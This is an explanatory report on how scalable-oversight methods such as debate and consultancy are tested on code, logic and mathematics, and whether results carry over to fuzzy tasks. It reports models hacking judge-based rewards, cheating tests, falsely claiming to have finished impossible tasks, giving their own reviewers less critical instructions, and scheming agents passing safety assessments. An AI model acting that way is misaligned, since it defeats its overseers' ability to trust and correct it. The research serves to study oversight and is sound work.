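# Final-answer grading and rubric grading as tests of scalable oversight

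## How oversight methods are tested, and why a test needs an answer key

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for the supervisor to check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision (labels, rewards or critiques) that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. In a standard example, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a million lines of very complicated code, and human reviewers cannot reliably tell whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

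To find out whether an oversight method works, researchers need tasks where they know how good each answer is. Most recent tests have used code, logic and mathematics, where a program can mark the answer. Mathematics tests usually use final-answer grading, which marks a solution only by whether its last line matches the known answer. For open-ended work, some researchers have proposed rubric grading, in which a grader marks the work against a list of criteria and combines the marks into a score.

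### From a verdict to a reward

Oversight has its largest effect during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, some procedure scores it with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. For this report, the main difference between training methods is where the reward comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that its scores reproduce those choices. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the standard method, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula. In this formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. The reward model can then score answers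 that no person has read.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model instead of people to judge answers, and the reward can be calculated directly from its verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads a solution to a mathematics problem and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The reward is the share of votes in favour, so six approvals give a reward of 0.75. If the judge tends to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training pushes the model towards producing it.

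The alternative is an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a scheme in which a program tests the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. The program scores the same answer the same way every time and uses almost no compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a learned reward model, by contrast, is an approximation, and the model in training can find and exploit its flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. Over-optimisation means training on an imperfect reward past the point where real quality starts to fall.

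Automatic checks aren't enough, because they don't cover everything people want from AI systems. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) calls tasks "fuzzy" when no simple algorithmic or hard-coded training signal is adequate for them. It contrasts them with the board game Go, where winning or losing was enough of a signal to train a program to surpass the best human players. Giving health advice, planning an experiment and writing a story all lack such a signal. A checkable task is one whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, by running hidden tests on code, matching a number or a grid exactly, or running a formal proof through a proof checker. Many jobs are only partly checkable. Hidden tests can show that code works but not that anyone could maintain it, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post that accompanied the 2026 debate-training paper, add that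 a coding agent may pass the tests by subverting what the user wanted. They also note that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which rules out quick human judgement even where a person would be competent to give it.

### The puzzle of testing

On a fuzzy task, a judge has to supply the reward, and the judge may be wrong. Leike (2024), in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduced the problem to a yes-or-no question that the supervisor must answer without access to the truth, such as whether a statement is true or whether a human came to harm somewhere in an agent's long series of actions. Progress on such a question seems impossible to measure at first, because someone who can't tell whether an answer is good also can't tell whether the oversight method picked out the good answers.

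Asking the supervisors whether they are satisfied does not help. According to one early reply to Cotra's post, the most likely failure is a system that looks good to its human supervisors without being good. A project that measures its success by human feedback would count that failure as a success.

Researchers test oversight methods on tasks where they know the truth and hide it from the judge. Their hidden record of how good each answer is serves as the answer key. Burns and colleagues say that nobody will have such a record for tasks that humans cannot evaluate, and that they allow themselves one for scientific purposes. Kenton and colleagues argue that if correct labels existed for a real task, developers would train on them directly and skip the judge. So, almost by design, this kind of test uses a task that did not need the method, and its value depends on how far the result carries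 over to tasks that do.

An answer key can come from several sources. Leike lists outcomes (run the code and see what happens) and better-informed people, but warns that neither will keep working, because eventually there will be no better expert to hire, and nobody wants to wait for the outcome to learn whether an agent harmed someone. Researchers can also tamper with an answer of unknown quality by planting a flaw in it, so they know that the altered version is most likely the worse of the two. Leike notes that it is hard to make planted flaws natural.

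### Sandwiching

Using better-informed people to test oversight is called sandwiching. Cotra proposed choosing a fuzzy task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to get expert-quality work out of the model. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program try to train a coding model to perform as well as one trained with expert software engineers' demonstrations and feedback. In another, people who know only one of two languages supervise a model that translates between them. The supervisors know less than the model, and the experimenters know more than both, but the experts' knowledge must stay out of the training.

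Bowman and colleagues turned this into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model, or how they use it, until they are convinced it performs well. The experts then check whether they are right. The outer loop repeats this with revised oversight methods. The aim is a method that makes the inner loop succeed on the first attempt, because in real use no expert will be available to check the result.

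The paper's own experiment was a modest proof of concept. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant they knew was unreliable. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension set built on stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to work with. The experiment used the datasets' labels in place of experts, a shortcut that later tests on code and mathematics share.

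| Accuracy, per cent | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the assistant scored higher than both the assistant alone and themselves unaided. This was encouraging in 2022, but the evidence is thin. Each task had five participants and 100 questions per condition. The researchers dropped one participant from each task because that person's unaided score (84 and 89 per cent) beat the model's best, which broke the experiment's premise that the model outperforms unaided participants. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer of a superhuman system would not. The group's overconfidence is more worrying, because an overseer without an answer key would have only confidence to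 go on. On the MMLU questions where the group's pooled answer reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time.

Much later work also replaces the less expert people with a weaker model. Burns and colleagues had small models label data for large ones, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges. This is fast and needs no recruitment, but it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that small models make the same kinds of mistakes people will make when they supervise something smarter than they are. Sandwiching also stops being possible once a model surpasses every human at a fuzzy task. In the appendix to the 2021 post, Cotra argued that techniques which had worked in sandwich settings would have a good chance of continuing to work, which is reasonable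 but uncertain.

### Who argues, and what the judge sees

In these tests, a model called the proposer gives an answer, and a judge, usually weaker than the proposer, delivers a verdict. The experimenters then compare the verdict with the answer key. Most of the methods under test give the judge some help, such as a critic, which is a model that examines the answer for the judge. The conditions differ in what information the judge receives.

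| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Debate | The problem, the answer, the proposer's defence and the critic's case |
| Consultancy | The problem, the answer and the proposer's defence |
| Answer-only judging | The problem and the answer |
| Direct question-answering | The problem alone, which the judge must solve |

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate, according to the short history in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). The gap between consultancy and answer-only judging, which some papers call "opening-only consultancy", measures the effect of hearing the proposer argue. The gap between debate and consultancy measures what the critic adds, though some debates stop after the critic's first statement. Direct question-answering shows how hard the task is for the judge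 on its own.

Experimenters also have to decide who chooses the answer a model defends. Several earlier studies assigned the consultant an answer, which was wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) object that this makes consultancy artificially weak, because the consultant must argue for an answer it would not have endorsed. They use open consultancy, where the model defends an answer it produced itself, and their critic is likewise free to agree with the proposer. One reader of their work replied that such a critic makes the method a scaffolded grader rather than an adversarial debate, and that the adversarial case is the one scalable oversight most needs to test. The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, also reported as "debate", test a different game in which the critic has an opponent's incentive: if the proposer's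 reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r.

### Measuring the judge

A judge that labels each answer "correct" or "incorrect" can approve a correct answer (a true positive, TP), reject an incorrect one (a true negative, TN), approve an incorrect one (a false positive, FP) or reject a correct one (a false negative, FN). All the usual measures combine the counts of these four outcomes.

If 60.8 per cent of answers are correct, a judge that approves every answer is 60.8 per cent accurate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal use this example in the post *When does debate help a weak judge?* to explain why they do not rely on accuracy.

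| Measure | Formula | Judge that approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all answers | 608 / 1,000 = 0.608 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 608 / 608 = 1 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 392 / 392 = 1 |
| F1 on correct answers | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 1,216 / 1,608 = 0.756 |
| F1 on incorrect answers | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0 / 392 = 0 |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the two F1 scores | 0.378 |
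| Youden's J | True positive rate − false positive rate | 1 − 1 = 0 |

This judge gives every answer the same mark, so it is useless as a source of reward, even though its accuracy of 60.8 per cent suggests some ability to judge. Its low macro-F1 shows the problem, and its J is exactly zero, which is also the average for any judge that guesses at random.

When the verdict is used for training, the false positive rate should be considered separately. A false negative wastes some effort by withholding reward from a good answer, but Elasky and colleagues stress that a false positive teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable.

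Macro-F1 has a fault of its own, which is that it moves with the share of answers that happen to be right. Let the same lazy judge loose on a set where 90 per cent are right, and its macro-F1 rises to 0.474 although it has learned nothing. J stays at zero. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a case where this changes the decision. Two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3 per cent are violations. One judge catches 76 per cent of them and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the harmless responses. The other catches 57 per cent and wrongly flags 8 per cent. Accuracy and macro-F1 both pick the second judge, while J picks the first, by 0.61 to 0.49. (Balanced accuracy, which some papers report, is (J + 1) / 2 and ranks judges identically.)

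One objection to macro-F1 in debate experiments is that it has the same fault. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so part of any difference between debate and consultancy scores might reflect approval rates. Elasky and colleagues checked this on one pair of models by calculating how random judges with the same approval rates would score. Such judges would score 0.498 at the debate judge's rate and 0.487 at the consultancy judge's, a difference of about one point, while the measured gap was 14 points. The objection is sound in principle, but it explains little of the gap for this pair.

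J also determines how much of a model's real improvement appears in its reward. If a share x of the model's answers is correct, the judge approves a share equal to TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x), where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Collot and colleagues conclude that a real improvement of Δx appears as J · Δx. With a J of 0.5, a model that improves by ten points appears to improve by five. Reward hacking can look like progress because the approved share also rises when the model learns to raise the judge's false positive rate. Kenton and colleagues therefore compare the judge's verdicts with the answer key throughout training. They use the Matthews correlation coefficient, (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)), and count a fall in it as reward hacking.

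One further measure concerns the model under supervision. Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered to express how much of the possible benefit a method delivers:

performance gap recovered = (result with the method − weak baseline) / (best achievable result − weak baseline)

A value of 0 means that the method did no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it did as well as training on the answer key. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's own score on the task as the baseline, while Kenton and colleagues use the peak accuracy of a model trained against the judge with no critic, so the two papers' percentages can't be compared directly. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the baseline reached an accuracy of 0.7263, debate 0.7474 and training on the answer key 0.7730. Debate therefore closed 2.11 percentage points of a 4.67-point gap, or about 45 per cent.

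## The case for testing on code, logic and mathematics first

Researchers who test oversight on code and puzzles mostly want to use it on other kinds of task. Elasky and colleagues call code and logic "calibrated testbeds" and name research ideation, experimental design and long-horizon planning as their eventual targets. Code and logic tasks are hard enough that a weak judge often makes mistakes, and regular enough that the experimenters know when it does.

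Code, logic and mathematics are practical to test on because they have an answer key. The main experiments produced more than 12,000 verdicts from five pairs of models under four conditions, and a program checked whether each answer was right. Kenton and colleagues similarly chose mathematics for their 2026 training experiment because it let them track reward hacking. Experts could in principle supply the same information on a fuzzy task, but they would have to grade a new batch of answers every time the model changed.

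These tasks also allow a real gap in ability between proposer and judge. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and then produces the output grid exactly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working alone, solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used, while Gemini 3 Flash, its judge, solved 12.5 per cent. The judge sees everything the proposer sees but is much less able to solve the puzzles. People would be in roughly the same position when overseeing a system much more capable than themselves.

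Arcadia Alignment's scalable oversight team, which studies debate as a training method, starts with tasks a program can mark because, if debate training brings no improvement there, "it almost certainly won't" on fuzzy ones. Success on checkable tasks is therefore necessary for success elsewhere but not sufficient, and the team plans to move on to tasks that are harder to verify.

### From hidden passages to visible problems

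The earliest debate experiments weakened the judge by hiding information from it. In the 2018 paper that proposed debate, the judge had to classify an image from a few pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. A recent rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, still uses this design, and its judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells.

Experiments with text followed the same plan, using long stories from the QuALITY dataset. In the first ones, human debaters argued for only one or two turns, and debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4.

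*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate using science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, one for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. A tool marked every quotation that appeared in the story, so the judge knew which quotations to trust.

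| Judge's accuracy, per cent | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5 per cent, so debate closed roughly 60 per cent of the gap between a judge with no help and one with full information. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This finding was more encouraging for anyone hoping to train models to win debates, because judges of debates became more accurate as the debaters grew more persuasive, while judges of consultancies became less accurate as the consultants grew more persuasive.

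But the judges seem to have spent much of their effort weighing quotations. A model judge's accuracy rose when Khan and colleagues removed the arguments and left the quotations, and fell when they removed the quotations instead. In a survey during the human trials, 81 per cent of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. In debates, 67 per cent of the wrong verdicts came about partly because the debater with the correct answer chose quotations poorly. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters were stronger than the judge only in what they had read, and that without verified quotations a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

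One reader objected that this was a narrow case, since future systems may well surpass their overseers in both reasoning and reading. The reader suggested testing debate on physics questions with a weaker model as judge, and comparing the results with the same judge working alone. Valentine, a co-author, agreed that debate needed results in other domains. Before turning to QuALITY, the team had spent a few weeks on tasks that hid nothing from the judge. Models weaker than GPT-4 judged too poorly to be useful, and a GPT-4 judge mostly did worse after reading a debate between copies of itself.

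Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues widened the tests to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, an article was hidden from the judge, as before. In five, nothing was hidden, and these included school mathematics (GSM8K), synthetic logic problems (PrOntoQA) and very hard science questions (GPQA). The ninth task added images. Gemini Pro 1.5 made the arguments, and four models of varying strength judged them.

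Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, though only the weaker kind of consultancy, in which the consultant's answer is assigned, as in Khan's experiment. Its advantage over a judge answering alone was less consistent. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When nothing was hidden, Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse after a debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the informative cases, because Gemma was too weak to follow the debates and Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. On that reading, debate gave a small benefit or none when the judge could see the whole problem.

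A team at New York University tried to get a much larger gap in ability by using human judges who could not program. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct, with access to a search engine. The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, then dropped the project in that form. On easy questions, the models could not defend a wrong answer competently. One had to argue that a function that counts sentences beginning with "I" would return 1 for "Hello world", and it appealed to the function's supposedly abstract and metaphorical logic. On harder questions, both sides made too many mistakes. Judges who heard only a consultant were often right anyway, so there was no persuasive deception for debate to overcome. The team did not count this as evidence against debate, which seems right.

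The pilots' problem matters for a proposal published the next year. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers had been measuring the wrong thing. Accuracy flatters a judge that believes whatever the model says: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, left to choose, argued for the correct answer on more than 90 per cent of a sample of GSM8K questions. They propose to measure how much a method rewards the model for telling the truth:

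agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. For the judge that believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is zero, as it should be.

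Sudhir and colleagues ran a small demonstration with 100 GSM8K questions in which only the stronger model had a calculator. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored below a judge who ignored the model. But the measure depends on the model lying well on request. If it lies as badly as the New York models did, p(false) is low and almost any method looks good. Sudhir and colleagues concede that their results assume current models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well, and that methods which do well on the benchmark might work only where the truth is available.

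### Does failure on code rule a method out?

Arcadia's inference is quite sensible. A critic who finds a bug can name an input on which the program gives the wrong output, and the judge can trace that input through the code. Few objections to an experimental design are as easy to check. A judge that can't tell a real counterexample from a false one is therefore unlikely to do better with a dispute about confounding variables.

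How much a failure on code should count against a method depends on how often methods that work on fuzzy tasks fail on code. In an invented example, a method has a 30 per cent chance of working on fuzzy tasks, and methods that don't work there fail on code 80 per cent of the time. If methods that do work there fail on code only 10 per cent of the time, a failure on code cuts the chance from 30 per cent to about 5. If they fail 40 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 18. Saying "almost certainly" requires a low rate like the first, and nobody has measured the actual rate.

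The number probably isn't tiny, because experiments can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the method. In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons on code and puzzles. By May, with stronger models and harder tasks, they and a third author found debate ahead for three of five pairs. Someone who had applied Arcadia's rule in February would have given up too early. Kenton and colleagues suspected in 2024 that models may also judge debates poorly for lack of practice, since developers fine-tune them mainly to answer questions directly.

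The other reason is that a critic can help a judge connect scattered evidence, which code problems hardly test. In a long plan for a medical trial, a rule about who may drop out might appear near the beginning and the definition of success forty pages later, and together they might make the drug look better than it is. A judge could understand both passages and never connect them. A critic who points them out gives the judge a small question about two paragraphs instead of a vague one about the whole plan. A competitive programming problem fits on a page or two, and a judge able to follow the critic's argument may be able to find the bug unaided, in which case debate shows no benefit. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that debate might help on open-ended work because the useful evidence there is often scattered or hard for a judge to find alone.

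The 2024 results fit this picture fairly well, since debate clearly helped most judges when the evidence was in an article they couldn't see and helped little when they could see everything. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) adds some evidence from outside the usual datasets. People judged disputed factual claims, and were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 10.0 percentage points on COVID-19 and 3.8 on climate change. The climate comparison is fairer, because its consultants argued for the side they preferred, and were right 92.5 per cent of the time, whereas the COVID-19 consultants were assigned a side.

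These results do not directly refute Arcadia's claim, which is about training. They concern the verdicts of judges reading arguments from models that had not been trained to debate. The hidden-passage experiments also used verified quotations. A critic of the trial plan could quote both passages accurately, but the judge would still have to work out whether they bias the result, which takes the kind of reasoning that code and logic do test. A method's failure on code is therefore a bad sign for fuzzy tasks if the judge could not tell sound objections from unsound ones, but much weaker evidence if the judge simply had little to learn from the critic.

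Tests with an answer key may also miss part of debate's purpose. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* points out that such tests treat defending any false statement as lying, although a liar must also believe the statement is false. The usual argument for debate is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A model that defends a wrong answer it believes does not test that argument, and models often make such honest mistakes on code problems.

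### Choosing a dataset

A suitable dataset needs a program that can mark answers, an answer key that matches what the task asks for, and questions that both the proposer and the judge get wrong often enough for a method to make a visible difference. Elasky and Nakasako went through many datasets before settling on theirs, and Elasky and colleagues list the rejected ones in their June 2026 post.

| Dataset | Task | Decision and reason |
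|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | Competitive programming | Kept: extra test cases make the marking more reliable |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grid puzzles | Kept: hard, and marked by exact match |
| OlymMATH-Hard, UCMO, IMO-AnswerBench | Competition mathematics | Kept in June, after extensive label repairs to IMO-AnswerBench |
| BigCodeBench, APPS | Programming | Rejected: unreliable labels |
| Omni-MATH | Competition mathematics | Rejected: unreliable labels |
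| ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, first ARC-AGI | Logic puzzles | Rejected: saturated |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | Rejected: saturated |

The May paper had excluded mathematics because, in pilot debates, a correct final answer could rest on reasoning that nobody had properly checked. BigCodeBench was dropped because its tests sometimes contradicted its instructions, so a correct judgment could be marked wrong. "Saturated" here means that the models scored about as high as the accuracy of the labels allows, so the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key.

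A saturated dataset hides differences between methods, because when nearly every answer is right, a critic has few mistakes to expose. In the February experiments, two answers from GPT-5-mini were both correct in 82 per cent of rounds on a repaired version of BigCodeBench, against 44 per cent on the first ARC-AGI. Elasky and Nakasako therefore gave more weight to the ARC-AGI puzzles. A dataset can also be too hard. On the same puzzles, two answers from Qwen3-8B were both correct in only 6 per cent of rounds.

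The judge's own ability matters as much. These are the rates at which each model in the May experiments solved the tasks alone:

| Task | Proposer | Solved, per cent | Judge | Solved, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7 | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2 | Qwen3-4B | 52.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | 67.7 | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 |
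| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8 |

On code the judges trail the proposers by only 9 to 13 percentage points, so these pairs provide little evidence about overseeing a system much more capable than its judge. The gaps on the puzzles are 32 and 50 points, but there are only 120 puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 45 of them wrong, and every estimate of how well its judge catches mistakes is based on those 45. The largest Qwen model gives about 257 wrong answers on code. Debate's estimated gain over consultancy is 14.0 points of macro-F1 for both pairs, but the 95 per cent interval is wider on the puzzles (6.1 to 22.7) than on code (10.5 to 17.8).

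Researchers can get more use out of an easy dataset by keeping only its hard questions. Arcadia Alignment did this with the first ARC-AGI, the programming dataset LiveCodeBench, and miniF2F, where a proof checker can verify the formal proofs. The team chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right less than 60 per cent of the time, and later checked its conclusions on questions picked more randomly. However, choosing questions that a model fails also selects for questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5 per cent of a dataset's questions have wrong keys and a model solves 90 per cent of the rest. The model appears to fail all of the mislabelled questions and really fails 9.5 per cent of the whole set, so about a third of its apparent failures are mistakes in the key. Formal proofs mostly avoid this problem because the checker tests the proof itself.

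These datasets also quickly become too easy as models improve. GSM8K, which Kenton and colleagues used in 2024 and Sudhir and colleagues in 2025, was already too easy for the better models by the time of the benchmark proposal. The New York pilots used questions from HumanEval and APPS, and by June 2026 Elasky and Nakasako had rejected APPS and an extended version of HumanEval. They found the first ARC-AGI the more informative of their datasets in February but listed it as saturated in June, as they moved to stronger models. CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2 were still hard enough in May, when the best proposers failed on between a quarter and two-fifths of the tasks. Developers have since replaced those models with stronger ones, so anyone repeating the experiment would first have to check that the proposers still make enough mistakes to study.

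## The doubt that results on checkable tasks carry over to fuzzy ones

Even a dataset that stayed hard for years would not show whether a method that works on code also works on research plans. Elasky and colleagues call this transfer a hypothesis, not a finding. Sceptics doubt it for several separate reasons, some much stronger than others.

### What a fuzzy task lacks

*9 Kinds of Hard to Verify Tasks* compares sorting tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, because tasks can be hard to verify for quite different reasons. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, a checker can handle many solutions at once, its verdict correlates closely with quality, and it can rank solutions. A competitive programming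 problem has most of these properties, while a plan for an experiment may have none.

Many programs can solve the same programming problem, and one set of tests accepts them all. On fuzzy tasks, two good answers, such as two plans for an experiment, may have almost nothing in common, and experts may disagree about which is better. A fuzzy task may also have no good answer. Perhaps nobody can yet design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A judge that rewards the best of eight attempts would then reward a bad one. False positive rates and macro-F1 are also hard to define on fuzzy tasks, because they require a count of incorrect answers. In the 2024 talk, Leike conceded that fuzzy tasks might have no single correct answer, but he thought that a truth existed and was usually out of reach.

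Having many good answers is not a serious obstacle in itself. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bus in a photograph, which people easily recognise without being able to state the rule they use. The paper focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. More opinions don't help much on these tasks, because the judges tend to make the same mistake.

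The evidence against an answer may also be hard to get. In the mildest case, it is only slow or expensive to get, like the result of a drug trial that takes years. One reader of *9 Kinds of Hard to Verify Tasks* expected AI to take over tasks with only this problem much sooner than the others. Evidence may also be scattered, as in the medical-trial plan described earlier, but that is as much a reason to try debate as to doubt it.

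The problem is worst when nobody can safely collect the evidence. Griffin (2026), in *Automating Alignment May Be Harder than Automating Capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a patient. Some fuzzy work avoids the trade-off. A company could judge a document about its culture by the document's later effect on profits. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, may not avoid it, because people can't release a misaligned superintelligence, learn from the catastrophe and try again.

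The sceptics' best argument against carrying over debate results is that a true objection can settle a dispute about a checkable task but may not settle one about a fuzzy task. A genuine failing input shows that a program is wrong, and a counterexample does the same for a proposed rule in a grid puzzle. But if a critic says that a research plan's sample is unrepresentative, the judge could confirm this and still not know whether the plan is bad, because the same is true to some degree of almost every study. Experiments on code test whether a judge can verify an objection, but not whether it can decide how much a true objection should count. They also give little warning of critics who make good work look bad with many small, accurate complaints, because a correct program has no failing input to find.

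Lastly, the models may share errors. When a program marks the answers, a mistake that proposer, critic and judge all make still shows up in the results, but on a fuzzy task it may not. If 20 of a proposer's 100 answers are wrong and the judge misses 30 per cent of wrong answers, 6 get through. If half of the wrong answers come from a misconception the judge shares, and it misses all of those and 30 per cent of the rest, 13 get through. A critic from the same family of models might not object to the answers based on that misconception either.

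Ryan Greenblatt reports a similar experience in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). On hard-to-check tasks, work with AI often seems to go well but later turns out to have been much less useful. Asking a separate copy of the AI to review the work helps, and gives a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. But when AIs launch their own reviewers, they sometimes give instructions that make the review less critical. This is one user's impression rather than a measurement, but measurements are hard to get on such tasks.

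### Why reviewers may miss an AI researcher's errors

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, apply these worries to a plan for automating alignment research. AI agents and people would study the next generation of agents and produce an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it. They argue that the research could still look convincing but contain errors that nobody notices, which could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system they believe is safe.

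The assessment depends on at least two judgements that are hard to supervise. One is how much indirect tests, such as honesty evaluations or experiments on deliberately misaligned models, reveal about behaviour when mistakes would be disastrous. The other is how to combine many findings that may all be wrong for the same reason.

Human researchers make errors too, so the argument depends on an agent's errors being harder for reviewers to catch. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why they would be. Some mistakes will be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the test's purpose to the model under test, which a reviewer might not think to check. Some arguments may be too difficult for any human reviewer to assess. Agents also produce a great deal of work, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. Finally, training on human approval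 removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

An invented example shows how that last effect could mislead. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 80 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which they catch 10 per cent of the time. Reviewers find 74 errors and miss 26. Training then removes 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, leaving 8 and 18. Reviewers now find 9, so the work looks about eight times cleaner, but they still miss 17. This kind of selection makes the reviewers' findings a poor guide to the quality of the research. It does not by itself make the research worse, since the number of missed errors also fell. That number would rise if training also taught the agent new, more convincing mistakes, or if the agent wrote ten times as much.

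The paper's evidence from current models supports its claim about undetected errors only indirectly. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models often present failure as success, but they count only the cases that were caught. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are easy to catch at present, and their claim about undetected errors is a plausible forecast.

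The case about combining evidence is stronger, because it doesn't require any single study to contain a mistake. The paper imagines ten studies, each suggesting that the next agent is not scheming, which all rely on one theory of how agents behave. To put invented numbers on it, suppose researchers start at even odds that the agent is scheming. A safe agent passes every study, while a scheming agent passes each with probability one half. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to

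(1/2)¹⁰ / (1 + (1/2)¹⁰) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes everything. The probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101, and the probability of scheming after ten passes is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9 per cent. More studies of the same kind would barely lower that probability.

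In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, but the field abandoned it after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Developers who deploy a misaligned system may not get a chance to correct their mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks reliably the first time. Direct training on human feedback won't achieve this, because people approve some wrong answers. The two remaining options are to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or to use scalable oversight to improve the reward on the hard tasks.

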